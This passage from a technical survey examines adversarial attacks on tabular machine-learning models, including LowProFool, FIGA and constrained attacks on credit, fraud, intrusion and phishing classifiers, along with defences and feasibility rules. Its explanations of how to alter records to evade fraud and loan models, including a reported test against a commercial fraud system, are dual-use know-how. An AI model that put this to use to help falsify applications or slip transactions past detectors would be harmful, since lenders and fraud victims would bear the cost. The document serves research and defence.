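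An attacker could easily make DeepFool use the weighted norm by multiplying every column by its feature weight and running DeepFool on the rescaled table. This works because the ordinary norm of a change in the rescaled table equals the weighted norm of the same change in the original table. For the linear model above, this attack would reach (0.24, 3.82) in one step. It would still need a way to keep features within their range limits, which DeepFool does not include.

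LowProFool's formula is closer to the one that Szegedy and colleagues used in practice. They also added a multiple of the perturbation's size to the loss for the target class and kept each value within a range. LowProFool differs mainly in weighting the features and not squaring the norm. Szegedy and colleagues also searched for a good value of their constant, whereas LowProFool takes λ as given.

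Carlini and Wagner's attack has the same two-part structure, but its constant c multiplies the part that rewards misclassification, so a large c corresponds to a small λ. Their binary search for the smallest c that succeeds is equivalent to searching for the largest λ that succeeds, which is where the linear example comes closest to the best answer. LowProFool could use the same search, but it would have to run several times per record.

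Another difference is that their attack's reward for misclassification stops growing once the target class has the highest logit. After that, only the penalty changes the perturbation, pulling it back towards the boundary. LowProFool's cross-entropy loss continues to push for more confidence, which is why the applicant in the example with λ = 0.5 ends up with a 78% chance of a loan when just over 50% would have been enough.

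### The 2019 experiment

Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on four credit datasets. They trained a neural network on each and attacked 250 test records per dataset, with FGSM and DeepFool for comparison.

LowProFool switched the predicted class of between 214 and 242 of the 250 records, depending on the dataset, a success rate of 0.856 to 0.968. These figures count every altered record that stayed within the observed ranges, even if it broke some other rule. The margin of error is about four percentage points for the lowest rate and two for the highest.

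As in the linear example, LowProFool keeps the weighted norm small at the expense of a larger ordinary norm. Its perturbations were about 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in the ordinary norm on all of the four datasets except Australian Credit.

Some variation between datasets is to be expected. For a linear model without range limits, DeepFool's weighted norm exceeds the smallest possible one by a factor of

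‖v ⊙ w‖ · ‖w ⊘ v‖ / ‖w‖²

where ⊘ means dividing entry by entry. In the example with income and pets, the factor is 1.98. It falls to 1 when all the features that the model uses have the same weight, and then LowProFool has nothing to gain. Its advantage thus depends on how unevenly the correlations are spread, and on how much room the low-weight columns leave before clipping.

LowProFool's smaller weighted norm compared with the other attacks is also weak evidence that its changes are hard to notice, because LowProFool minimises that norm, while FGSM and DeepFool do not use the feature weights. The result mainly confirms that the search works. Comparing LowProFool with DeepFool on the rescaled table would be a harder test, because DeepFool would then pursue the same goal by a different method. Using other measures of imperceptibility, He and colleagues later ranked LowProFool last of three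 attacks that set no fixed limit on the size of a change.

DeepFool does not always have the lowest weighted norm among the unweighted attacks. In the two-feature example, an FGSM step just large enough to win the loan changes both features by 0.83. Its weighted norm is 0.75, against 0.87 for DeepFool, because FGSM changes pets as much as income, while DeepFool concentrates on income. However, FGSM's single step may fail to change the model's prediction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some image datasets FGSM could not fool the model on every input, however large the step.

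Comparing attacks by the average size of their successful changes favours the attack with more failures, because the records on which an attack fails are often those that would have needed the largest changes. The fairest comparison uses only the records on which every attack succeeded.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also warn that imprecise attacks can give a misleading picture of how robust a model is. The same caution applies to the weighted norms that LowProFool finds. A successful attack proves that a change of that size can switch the label, but a better search might find a smaller one. If LowProFool fails, the record may still be vulnerable, since a smaller λ or more steps might have succeeded.

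Ballet and colleagues left out the columns with unordered categories. These would have been a problem for the search as well as for the weights, because there is no small step from "employed" to "self-employed". Leaving them out also changes the model under attack. A bank model that uses employment status would have more information, and the remaining columns might matter less to its predictions, so the success rates do not directly apply to it.

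Ballet and colleagues treated whole-number columns as continuous. Rounding the values afterwards can undo an attack, particularly when the least noticeable successful change moves the applicant only just past the decision boundary. Suppose the pets column runs from 0 to 10 before scaling, and the attack gets the loan approved with 3.3 pets and a score 0.002 above the boundary. Rounding down to 3 pets lowers the score by 0.006, so the model rejects the application again. Carlini and Wagner's repair for rounded pixels would be harder with 20 columns than with an image's 3,072 values, because there are fewer values to adjust to make up the lost score.

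In the experiment, LowProFool therefore required only that each feature stay between its smallest and largest observed values. The ideal problem required the altered record to belong to A, the set of valid records, but the experiment did not test whether the successful records were valid beyond staying within those ranges.

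## Other attacks that weight features by correlation, importance or effort

LowProFool needs a gradient, so it cannot attack decision trees, whose scores stay constant until a feature crosses a cut-off and then jump. Fraud detection relies heavily on tree-based models, so Cartella and colleagues at Sony adapted three black-box attacks that need only the model's scores or decisions. They also weighted features based on what investigators inspect instead of by correlation.

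### Weights based on what investigators check

ZOO minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of a loss, much like Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it works from the model's scores. Boundary starts with a large change that already produces the desired answer and, as *TabAttackBench* describes, refines it step by step without losing that answer. HopSkipJump adjusts its step size to make fewer queries.

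In their standard form, all three attacks failed on every record because they used the wrong decision threshold. Fraud is rare, so fraud models tend to give low risk scores, and operators flag transactions with scores well below 0.5. The threshold in the main experiment was 0.192, but the standard attacks used 0.5, so they treated a record with a score of 0.275 as already accepted and stopped. With the correct threshold, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%, counting infeasible records.

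The team then changed the distance that the attacks minimise. In the notation used here for LowProFool, the weight of feature j is

v_j = αh_j + β[(1 − h_j)(1 − s_j) + h_js_j]

where h_j is 1 if investigators check the feature and 0 if they do not, s_j is the feature's importance to the model, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that importance runs from 0 to 1. A checked feature then has a weight of 0.95 if its importance is 0.9, and 0.55 if its importance is 0.1. For an unchecked feature, the weights are 0.05 and 0.45. The attack therefore prefers features that matter to the model but that nobody checks.

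As with LowProFool, the search already favours influential features, so using these weights counts influence twice. Suppose a linear model has two unchecked features whose coefficients, 0.9 and 0.1, equal their importance. With equal weights, the best attack changes the first feature nine times as much as the second, but with weights of 0.05 and 0.45, it changes the first 729 times as much.

The attacks also correct impossible values during the search. They round whole-number features, set negative amounts to zero where they make no sense, and turn yes-or-no features into 0 or 1. The team one-hot encoded categories, giving each its own yes-or-no column. The correction sets the column with the largest value to 1 and the others in its group to 0. This lets an attack change an applicant's employment status, a feature that LowProFool's experiments left out. Correcting values during the search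 also avoids a final rounding that could undo a successful attack.

The main experiment used German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications with 20 features, and treated the 300 rejected applications as frauds. The team assumed that investigators would check ten features, including the loan's purpose and amount, and that applicants could not change four others, such as age and credit history. They attacked 82 applications that the model had correctly flagged. The table shows how many checked features each attack changed in total, after correcting impossible values.

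| Attack | Ordinary norm | Weighted norm | Weighted norm, four features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

All the attacks in the table succeeded on every application. The weights cut the number of changed fields by 64% for Boundary, but by only 16% for HopSkipJump and ZOO. The choice of attack mattered more, since ZOO with the ordinary norm changed fewer checked fields than Boundary with the weighted norm. Without the corrections, 87% of the values that HopSkipJump produced were impossible, compared with 1.6% for ZOO.

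The attack on one application needed to change only the entry for the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. Cartella and colleagues consider this small change highly imperceptible, but a bank might be able to look up the account's status.

They also tried the method on a fraud detection system in commercial use. They built a substitute model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, and submitted these to the real system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six of the 44 (13.6%). With so few transactions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 27%. No human inspected the six accepted transactions, so they are evidence that the attack can fool a working model, but not that an investigator would overlook the changes.

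### Weights based on effort

In network security, software rather than a person usually examines each connection, so whether the attacker can control a feature matters more than how much attention it gets. An intruder can send larger packets or wait longer between them, for example, but has little control over how quickly the victim's server replies. A change to the reply time may therefore be infeasible even if its norm is tiny.

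Teuffenbach, Piatkowska and Smith (2020), in *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection*, added a weight for the difficulty of changing each feature to the function that existing attacks minimise. They also assessed models' robustness using a measure of the effort an attack takes. Their attacks succeeded against neural networks that detect intrusions on two benchmark datasets. The weights resemble LowProFool's in form but represent effort instead of attention.

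The same information can help the designer of a detector choose features that are harder to manipulate. For this purpose, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Perturb-ability Score (PS) to Enhance Robustness Against Problem-Space Evasion Adversarial Attacks*, score how easily an attacker could change each feature of real network traffic. *NetDiffuser* (2026), a more recent attack on such detectors, identifies the constraints of network traffic and enforces them when generating adversarial examples.

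Some access control systems use a model to decide whether a user may open a file or use a system, based on information about the user and the resource. Nobi and colleagues (2022) extended LowProFool to this setting by keeping values within permitted ranges and requiring each one-hot group to represent a valid category. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022), a survey, describes attacks in which users hide or remove part of their information instead of altering it. A weighted norm can measure this change only after someone chooses a number to represent the missing entry.

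### Allowing larger changes to important features

Erdemir and colleagues use weights for defence. Their method is a form of adversarial training, in which an attack alters records while the model is learning, and the model learns to classify the altered records correctly. The attack is usually PGD with an allowed region such as ‖r‖ ≤ ε, which Erdemir and colleagues replace with

‖Ωr‖ ≤ ε

so the weights determine the shape of the region instead of adding a penalty. They set the matrix Ω in four ways:

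- From correlations, with the inverse weights described earlier, which are proportional to 1/|ρ_j|.
- From Shapley values, with each weight proportional to the inverse of the feature's absolute Shapley value.
- From expert knowledge, with a mask that confines changes to the features that attackers can alter.
- From the Mahalanobis distance, computed either from all the training records or only from those of the target class.

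In the earlier loan application, the inverse weights are 0.12 for salary, 0.24 for card debt and 0.96 for pets. With ε = 0.05, an applicant who changes only one feature could change his salary by up to 83,000 euros or his number of pets by up to half a pet. LowProFool's weights would instead allow a change of up to 11,000 euros or four and a half pets.

Erdemir and colleagues give important features larger limits because those features affect the model's score more, but an example in their appendix suggests another reason. With two features, a single limit of 0.5 on perturbation size protects the model too little along the first feature, while a single limit of 0.8 makes the regions around opposite classes overlap along the second, which lowers accuracy on unaltered records. Using 0.8 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second avoids both problems. A feature that correlates strongly with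 the label tends to have class averages far apart relative to its spread, so it allows larger changes before the regions overlap.

However, the printed algorithm may not make full use of the weights in Ω. When the perturbation r leaves the allowed region, the algorithm brings it back by multiplying all of r by a single number, which shortens r without changing its direction. For a linear model, whose gradient always points the same way, the perturbation would therefore have the same direction for any choice of Ω. For a neural network, Ω can affect the direction only indirectly, by changing where the next gradient is computed. The mask must also work differently from the printed formula, since a zero in Ω would leave a feature unlimited instead of fixing it.

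The team tested the method on malware detection, German Credit and Twitter spam. They report robust accuracy on malicious or high-risk records, which is the share of these records that the model still caught after they were altered. They trained each model with several perturbation sizes, and the table gives its best result from Erdemir and colleagues' appendix.

| Training | Malware | Credit | Spam |
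|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 73.0% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Uniform region | 90.2% | 70.6% | 89.6% |
| Correlation weights | 90.5% | 71.3% | 92.0% |
| Shapley weights | 90.5% | 71.3% | 91.4% |
| Mahalanobis, all records | 90.5% | 71.0% | 93.3% |
| Mahalanobis, target class | 90.9% | 71.0% | 92.5% |
| Expert mask | 95.8% | not tested | not tested |

Erdemir and colleagues compare the methods at equal average perturbation sizes, where the weighted regions do better in almost every case. On spam at size 0.3, for example, the uniform region reaches 58.3% and the weighted ones reach 65.0% to 69.4%. But a defender can choose the size, and at each method's best size most of the advantage on malware and credit disappears. On spam, the weighted regions keep an advantage of about four points, but accuracy on unaltered records falls by 1.4 points. The expert mask helps much more on malware,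 although it had an advantage because it allowed changes only to the groups of features that the test attacks affect.

The credit result is especially weak evidence. The test used 155 applications altered by LowProFool, so a difference of 0.7 percentage points is about one application. At equal perturbation sizes, the largest advantage of any weighted region over the uniform one is 2.6 points, or four applications. The model trained without adversarial examples correctly classified 69.7% of unaltered applications, about the same as if it had labeled every applicant a good risk.

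Erdemir and colleagues were surprised that training with correlation weights did not clearly work best against LowProFool, which also uses correlations. But the training and the attack use correlations in opposite directions. LowProFool mainly changes weakly correlated features, such as the number of pets, and this training prepares the model least for those changes.

They also computed certificates, which guarantee that no perturbation within a given region can fool the model. For the same spam model, 35% of spammers had a certificate with the uniform region and 80% with a Mahalanobis region. The difference comes from the change of region, so it does not mean that the model became safer.

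### Changing the most important features

In *Feature Importance Guided Attack*, Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021) explicitly reject Ballet and colleagues' argument that an attacker should change the less important features. Their attack, FIGA, changes the most important ones. The attacker doesn't need to know the gradient or the type of model, but must know which features the model uses and their averages in each class.

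FIGA ranks the features by one of five standard measures of importance and selects the top n. It then moves each of them towards the average of the target class. If legitimate websites have longer addresses than phishing sites, for instance, it lengthens the phishing site's address. After rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, it changes each selected feature by

(ε/n) · Σ_k x_k

where ε sets the strength of the attack and the sum covers all the features of the original record. FIGA has no penalty for large changes. Suppose the rescaled values of a website add up to 6. With ε = 0.5 and n = 5, each selected feature moves by 0.6, more than half its range. With ε = 4 and n = 20, each would move by 1.2, so clipping leaves all 20 at the end of their ranges.

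The attack rounds whole-number features towards their original values. It treats each one-hot column separately, so a record could end up with two categories or none.

Gressel and colleagues tested FIGA on about 349,000 websites with 52 features each. They measured success as the relative drop in the share of phishing sites that the model caught. When they allowed any change within the observed ranges, success rates were 96% to 100% against six models, counting infeasible records. The three tree-based models were harder to fool and needed the largest ε tested, 4.0. The choice of ranking made little difference, but they did not test a reversed ranking, which would have addressed the disagreement with Ballet and colleagues more directly.

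The team then built real phishing pages. To avoid breaking them, they only added invisible elements to the code, such as links and images, so they could increase only eight features. They extracted all the features again afterward, because adding one element can change several of them. Adding an image, for example, also adds text to the page's code.

| Model | Success with any change within range | Success with real pages |
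|---|---|---|
| FastAI neural network | 100% | 21.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 100% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 1.4% |
| Decision tree | 98.7% | 24.0% |
| XGBoost | 99.5% | 8.5% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 10.7% |

The average for real pages was 13%, although the paper's introduction gives 52%, which does not match its results. Logistic regression was the easiest model to fool with unrestricted records but the hardest with real pages, so high success rates on unrestricted records don't reliably show which models are vulnerable in practice. Gressel and colleagues expect that changing the address or removing elements would improve the attack.

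### Why both strategies can work

LowProFool and FIGA have to get past different observers. A loan officer reads many of the entries the model uses, so changing an important one is risky. A visitor to a phishing site sees the displayed page, while the model uses features of its address and code. The attacker can change the most important feature in Gressel and colleagues' ranking by adding hundreds of hidden links, without altering what the visitor sees. The researchers opened 100 of the altered pages and found them visually identical to the originals.

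The attackers also differ in what they know about the model. LowProFool uses the gradient, so it can find a feature that correlates weakly with the label but still influences this particular model. FIGA's attacker doesn't have the gradient and cannot tell which minor features the model uses, but can reasonably expect it to use the major ones, which is a good reason to start with those.

The strategies also fail in different ways. The least visible change may reach the limit of the feature's range before it changes the model's answer, as in the earlier example with income and pets. The most effective change may be impossible to make, or an investigator may check for it. Cartella and colleagues try to combine the advantages by weighting features to favour influential ones that escape inspection, but the attacker has to be able to identify those features.

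Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish rules about which features can change, rules about their ranges and types, and rules about relations between them. The table compares the methods and the rules they enforce.

| Method | Meaning of the weight | Where it enters | Feature types | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowProFool, by Ballet and colleagues | Correlation with the label, as a stand-in for attention | Penalty | Numbers and ordered categories | Observed ranges |
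| Cartella and colleagues | Human inspection and importance to the model | Distance that the attack minimises | Numbers, yes-or-no features, one-hot categories | Fixed features, types, no negative values where impossible |
| Teuffenbach and colleagues | Difficulty of changing the feature | Objective of the attack | Network-traffic features | Constraints specific to network traffic |
| Nobi and colleagues | Extends LowProFool | Penalty | Numbers and one-hot categories | Permitted ranges, valid categories |
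| Erdemir and colleagues | Inverse importance, or correlations between features | Allowed region during training | Numbers, treated as continuous | Fixed features with the mask; correlations only approximately |
| FIGA, by Gressel and colleagues | Importance, used only to rank features | Choice of features to change | Numbers and separate one-hot columns | Observed ranges and whole numbers; for real pages, also the relations between features |

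## Whether the weighted changes are hard to notice

Ballet and colleagues wanted changes that an expert would overlook, but they scored every attack by the weighted norm, which only LowProFool minimises. A fairer test needs a measure independent of the attack, and He and colleagues proposed four. They used these to compare LowProFool with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

### Four measures without feature weights

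- Proximity, the length of the perturbation in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.
- Sparsity, the number of features that change.
- Deviation, the Mahalanobis distance between the original and the altered record.
- Sensitivity, the size of each change divided by the feature's standard deviation. The same change counts for more in a column where most records lie close together.

A lower value on each of the four measures is supposed to mean a less noticeable change, but it does not always do so. Deviation, for instance, measures how far a record has moved, not how unusual it has become. If a patient's blood pressure changes from two standard deviations above average to the average, it has moved a long way, even though the new value is more ordinary than the old one.

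LowProFool accepts only numbers, so He and colleagues could run it on just two of their five datasets. Diabetes has 768 patients with eight measurements each, and Breast Cancer has 569 patients with 30 each. They attacked three models on each dataset: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (which also classifies by the sign of a weighted sum) and a small neural network. After searching over settings, they chose λ = 0.5 and at most 100 steps for LowProFool. FGSM and PGD could change each feature by up to 0.3.

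After LowProFool's changes, the models misclassified 73% to 76% of the diabetes records and 97% to 98% of the breast cancer records, including infeasible ones. DeepFool had the same success rate in five of the six cases and a slightly higher one in the sixth.

The modest diabetes figures are probably close to the maximum, because the models were only 75% to 77% accurate before the attack. With two classes, an attack that switches every prediction also corrects the model's mistakes, and those records count as failures. The breast cancer results support this explanation, because they suggest that the attack never failed there. LowProFool changed at least 29.94 of the 30 features on average, and the toolbox that He and colleagues used returns a record unchanged when the attack fails. A single failure among the 114 test records would have lowered that average to 29.74 or less.

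This also casts doubt on the trade-off between success and imperceptibility that He and colleagues inferred. They found that successful attacks by LowProFool, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method made larger changes than unsuccessful ones. But if the model had already misclassified many of the "unsuccessful" records before the attack, a simpler explanation is that such records tend to lie near the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to change the prediction.

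### How far the records move

The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations. He et al. left out Carlini and Wagner's attack on the support vector machine because it succeeded on fewer than 30% of records.

| Dataset and model | LowProFool | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Diabetes, neural network | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
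| Diabetes, support vector machine | 0.66 | 0.23 | – | 0.78 |
| Breast Cancer, logistic regression | 1.30 | 1.70 | 0.44 | 1.53 |
| Breast Cancer, neural network | 1.71 | 1.54 | 0.28 | 1.42 |
| Breast Cancer, support vector machine | 0.95 | 0.39 | – | 1.50 |

On the Diabetes dataset, LowProFool's changes are two to three times as long as DeepFool's. With logistic regression, they are almost as long as those of FGSM, which does not search for a small change. LowProFool's largest change to any one feature averages 0.35 to 0.52, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for DeepFool. If the features are scaled from 0 to 1, as seems likely from the figures, the most-changed feature typically moves by about a third to a half of its range.

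The sensitivity scores on Diabetes support the same conclusion, at 1.18 to 1.35 for LowProFool and 0.41 to 0.57 for DeepFool. The printed formula sums the changes over all features, but the scores are too small for a sum and look like averages. If they are averages, LowProFool moves a typical measurement by more than one standard deviation.

The deviation scores are less trustworthy. A Mahalanobis distance is at least as large as the change in any single feature, measured in standard deviations. He and colleagues report a deviation of only 0.11 to 0.14 for LowProFool on Diabetes, but the sensitivity scores imply a larger value, even if they are sums over eight features.

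On the Breast Cancer dataset, LowProFool's changes are shorter than DeepFool's for logistic regression and longer for the other two models. The logistic regression result is suspicious because that model has a flat decision boundary, and DeepFool is supposed to take the shortest path to it. The changes from Carlini and Wagner's attack were only 0.44 long, although the attack succeeded on fewer records (91%).

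DeepFool may have worked from probabilities instead of logits. A probability near 0 or 1 barely changes when the input changes, so a linear approximation places the boundary too far away. For a record with a logit of 3, the first step would change the logit by about 10, although a change of 3 would reach the boundary. This possible error makes DeepFool's figure of 1.70 a poor baseline for LowProFool. *TabAttackBench*, a later benchmark that shares authors with this study, runs DeepFool on the logits.

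### Why nearly every feature changes

All five attacks changed at least 7.4 of the eight diabetes measurements on average, and nearly all of the 30 in Breast Cancer. LowProFool is meant to leave important features alone, but it still changes this many because it uses the ℓ2 norm.

Once some other feature has changed, the penalty has zero gradient for any feature still at its original value. The loss has a nonzero gradient for every feature that affects the score, so a small enough change to such a feature always lowers the total objective. A larger weight only makes the final change smaller. A weighted ℓ1 penalty would resist any change with constant strength λv_j, so a feature would keep its original value unless the loss gradient for it were larger than λv_j.

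Whether a small change to an important column goes unnoticed depends on how the loan officer checks it. An officer who only asks whether a salary is credible for the job will accept an extra 1,000 euros. An officer who compares the salary with a payslip will notice any difference, so the applicant would do better to leave it unchanged.

Counting changed features also has a weakness, because a change of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5. Against logistic regression on Diabetes, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed all eight measurements and LowProFool changed an average of 7.4, but LowProFool's perturbations were almost four times as long. Rounding the whole-number columns would undo some of the smaller changes.

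### Was the comparison fair to LowProFool?

LowProFool is designed to allow large changes to low-weight features, but none of the four measures accounts for the weights. Ranking attacks by the ℓ2 length of their changes favours DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimise that length, just as the 2019 ranking favoured LowProFool. He et al. did not report weighted norms, so we cannot tell from their averages whether the large changes were to features that an expert would ignore.

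In both diabetes records for which He and colleagues show results, LowProFool changed all six listed measurements by more than DeepFool did, so no choice of positive weights would make those six changes less noticeable than DeepFool's. The search seems to have gone too far, as in the linear example with a small λ. They used the same λ for both datasets and all three models, and a separate search for λ on each record might have given much smaller changes.

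The two datasets are also a narrow basis for judging the idea. Both are medical, and a patient rarely has a reason to falsify a glucose test. Neither has an obvious equivalent of the number of pets, which the model uses but nobody checks.

*TabAttackBench* describes LowProFool's changes as imperceptible to humans but does not test the attack. It compares FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the basic iterative method (essentially PGD without the random start) on 11 datasets and four models. On Adult, a dataset of census records, nearly every record altered by FGSM, PGD or the basic iterative method counted as an outlier. The rates were 20% to 46% for DeepFool and 14% to 34% for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

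If shorter changes generally produce fewer outliers, LowProFool's longer changes would be a disadvantage. But the benchmark's formula again measures the distance from the original record, while its text describes the distance from the centre of the data. Some of its other figures also need checking. For example, it reports an average ℓ2 distance of 4.42 for PGD against one model on Adult, but changing 105 columns by at most 0.3 each gives a distance of at most 3.07.

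### When software does the checking

A bank can also use software to detect unusual records. Itzhakev and colleagues trained anomaly detectors separately on genuine records from each class, then tested each altered record against the class the model had assigned to it. A refused applicant who falsifies a few entries may still look ordinary among refused applicants, but once the model classifies him as a good risk, the detector compares him with people who got loans. LowProFool might be particularly vulnerable to this check because it is designed to keep the important columns close to their original values, and in those columns the applicant would still resemble the people the bank refused.

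Itzhakev and colleagues did not test this, because LowProFool was not among their attacks. Four of their seven attacks train a substitute neural network and, unlike LowProFool, change the most important features first, together with the features most correlated with them. A fifth chooses features at random, and the other two are Boundary and HopSkipJump. The targets were tree-based models trained on three datasets: Twitter users labelled as hateful or not, intensive-care patients, and video transmissions.

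On the Twitter data, the attacks that used a substitute changed about 7 of the 115 features, while Boundary and HopSkipJump changed about 103. For most of the substitute attacks, an autoencoder still flagged every altered record. This detector is a network that learns to reproduce genuine records and flags those it reproduces badly. The other detector, an isolation forest, flags records that are easy to separate from the rest with random splits, and it missed the altered records.

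On the intensive-care data, where attackers could change only 45 of the 74 features, the detectors flagged far fewer records. The autoencoder still caught 60% to 90% of the records altered by the random attack and by one of the importance-based attacks. On the video data, it flagged 85% to 100% of the altered records for almost every attack. Some of the flagged records had very small ℓ2 changes, which suggests that a small perturbation isn't necessarily hard to detect.

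The detectors wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of genuine records. At that rate, 10,000 genuine applications would produce 380 false alarms, which someone would have to review.

A second test used Shapley values. It flagged a record if any feature contributed more or less to the prediction than it did for any genuine record of the same class. This gives a rough idea of whether changes to important features stand out, and the answer varied:

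| Data and model under attack | Random features | Features ranked by a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, gradient boosting | 100% | 25.6% |
| Twitter, random forest | 100% | 50.0% |
| Video, gradient boosting | 0.4% | 64.3% |
| Video, random forest | 0.0% | 79.0% |

Each percentage is the share of successful adversarial records that the test flagged. On the Twitter data, changing important features led to a lower percentage than changing random ones for all four models. On the video data, it led to a higher percentage for three of the four. Some of these percentages are based on very few records. For example, the random attack fooled the Twitter random forest with only about five of 182. Randomly chosen features are also not necessarily unimportant, so the comparison is at best indirect evidence about LowProFool.

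### Noticeability or cost

The original claim concerned human experts. The studies by He and colleagues and by Itzhakev and colleagues used formulas and software instead, so their results do not address it. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* pointed out this gap in 2024. Sharif and colleagues had already shown how to close it for images by asking people. For loans, researchers could give loan officers a mix of genuine and altered applications, allow them the usual time, and record which entries they query. This would test the feature weights as well as the attack.

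Kireev and colleagues propose limiting how much the attacker spends instead of how noticeable the changes are. They also propose a utility limit, under which the gain from the altered record must exceed the cost by enough to make the attack worthwhile. An expensive change may then make sense for a large fraud but not for a small one, even if it looks the same in both records.

He and colleagues explain that the method finds such changes with a greedy best-first graph search. Each possible record is a point in the graph, and each permitted change is a link to another record. The search repeatedly continues from the most promising record found so far. It does not need small steps, so it can change a phone model or an employment status as easily as a salary.

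Ballet and colleagues' position is stronger where a person checks records that the model has approved, as the loan officer in their example does. In fraud detection, investigators often see only the transactions that the model flags, so an attack that fools the model also keeps the transaction from the investigator. The six altered transactions that Cartella and colleagues got past a commercial system went through automatically. In such cases, an investigator's habits matter much less than what the attacker has to pay for a new phone or a stolen card.

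Where people do check, the two positions are compatible, because getting caught is one of the costs. Suppose a loan is worth 5,000 euros to an applicant and being caught would cost him 10,000 euros. Forging a payslip costs 500 euros and carries a 10% risk of discovery, so the expected profit is 0.9 × 5,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 − 500, or 3,000 euros. Lying about pets costs nothing and carries a 2% risk, so the expected profit is 4,700 euros. If the bank starts checking pets and that risk rises to 20%, the expected profit from lying about them falls to 2,000 euros, which is less than the profit from forging the payslip.

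This calculation requires a probability of discovery, which the weighted norm does not provide. Dyrmishi and colleagues call a record plausible if it seems realistic and coherent, particularly to a human observer or domain expert. Plausibility therefore depends on the whole record. To turn a weighted norm into a risk, a bank would need data on which false entries its officers catch.

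## What makes an altered record feasible

An altered record is feasible if it satisfies every constraint that real records of its kind obey. Feasibility is stricter than plausibility. Two loan officers may disagree about whether an application is plausible, but checking feasibility needs no such judgement once the constraints are written down. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* calls the full set of constraints Ω and requires x + r to satisfy Ω while keeping r short. Ω supplies the rules missing from LowProFool's ideal problem, which referred only to a set A of valid records.

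### The four kinds of constraint

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, introduced the four kinds of constraint that later work uses. Each has a simple example on a loan application:

- Some features cannot change. If the bank copies the date of birth from a passport, the applicant cannot alter his age.
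- Each feature has a range. Nobody has a negative number of pets.
- Each feature has a type. The number of pets is a whole number, and employment status is one entry from a fixed list.
- Some features depend on others. Total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* gives a formal example from the records of Lending Club, a lender whose loan data are public:

(term = 36 ∨ term = 60) ∧ (open accounts ≤ total accounts)

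Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The first part restricts the loan term to 36 or 60 months, and the second is a relation between two features. Suppose an application asks for 36 months and lists 8 open accounts out of 20. Changing the term to 48 months breaks the first part, even though 48 lies between the two permitted values and clipping would not change it. Raising the number of open accounts to 21 breaks the second part, even if other borrowers have 21.

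The same notation can express conditional rules. In a dataset of web addresses, the rule that an address containing "http" must also contain a slash becomes (http = 0) ∨ (slashes > 0). Formulas can also refer to a feature's original value, which lets them require that a feature stay fixed or change in only one direction. In a dataset of network traffic, for example, an attacker can add connections but cannot remove any.

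Relations can be linear, like the sum of debts, or non-linear, like a column that must equal debt divided by income. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) covers both kinds and defines an attack as the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm that fools the model and satisfies the constraints. It assumes the attacker knows both the model and the constraints.

The choice of rules affects which records count as feasible. For the Lending Club data, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* defines ten relations, three of them linear. It holds fixed the 19 features that the lender controls, and takes each feature's range from the smallest and largest values in the training data. A real applicant who earns more than anyone in the training data would therefore count as infeasible.

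It can also be unclear which features an attacker cannot change. He and colleagues include among these the features that should not change for ethical reasons, such as sex or ethnic group in a loan application, but a fraudster may lie about them. The researchers also treat marital status as fixed in a census dataset, although people marry and divorce. In a security test, a feature should count as fixed only if the attacker cannot get a false value accepted.

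### Feasible, imperceptible, typical and correctly labelled

He and colleagues use "feasibility" for ranges alone, and treat fixed features and relations as separate properties of an imperceptible change. It is easier to see what an attack has achieved if feasibility covers all the rules and imperceptibility covers only what a person would notice. Two further conditions are that the record is statistically typical and that its true label stays the same. An altered loan application can meet any of the four conditions and fail another:

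| Altered application | Condition met | Condition failed |
|---|---|---|
| A shop assistant claims a salary of 180,000 euros | Feasible | Imperceptible |
| Debts of 12,000 and 3,000 euros, with a total of 15,001 | Imperceptible | Feasible |
| Every number equals the average for all applicants, including 1.3 pets | Typical | Feasible |
| An applicant really pays off his card debt and becomes a good risk | Feasible | True label kept |
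| An applicant with one pet falsely claims ten | True label kept | Typical |

The application made of averages is at the centre of the data, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero. It satisfies the rule about total debt, because the average total equals the sum of the average debts. But it fails on type, because it lists 1.3 pets and the number of pets must be whole. It can also break non-linear relations. Suppose one applicant owes 10,000 euros on an income of 20,000, and another owes 30,000 on an income of 100,000. Their ratios of debt to income are 0.5 and 0.3, so the averaged application lists a ratio of 0.4, but its debt divided by its income is 0.33.

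The opposite mistake is to treat a statistical tendency as a rule. He and colleagues argue that a change in income must be consistent with age and education. Few 22-year-olds have very high incomes, but some do, so a rule that excluded them would exclude genuine records.

The true label depends on the applicant's real circumstances. A lie about salary, however large, does not affect an applicant's ability to repay a loan, but a real pay rise might. If the pay rise makes the applicant a good risk, the model is right to approve the loan. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that Kireev's team object to requiring the true label to stay the same, because they consider a feasible change that achieves the attacker's goal a threat even if the label changes too. This makes sense if the bank wants to know how people can influence its decisions, but a decision that changes along with the true label should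 not count as a mistake by the model.

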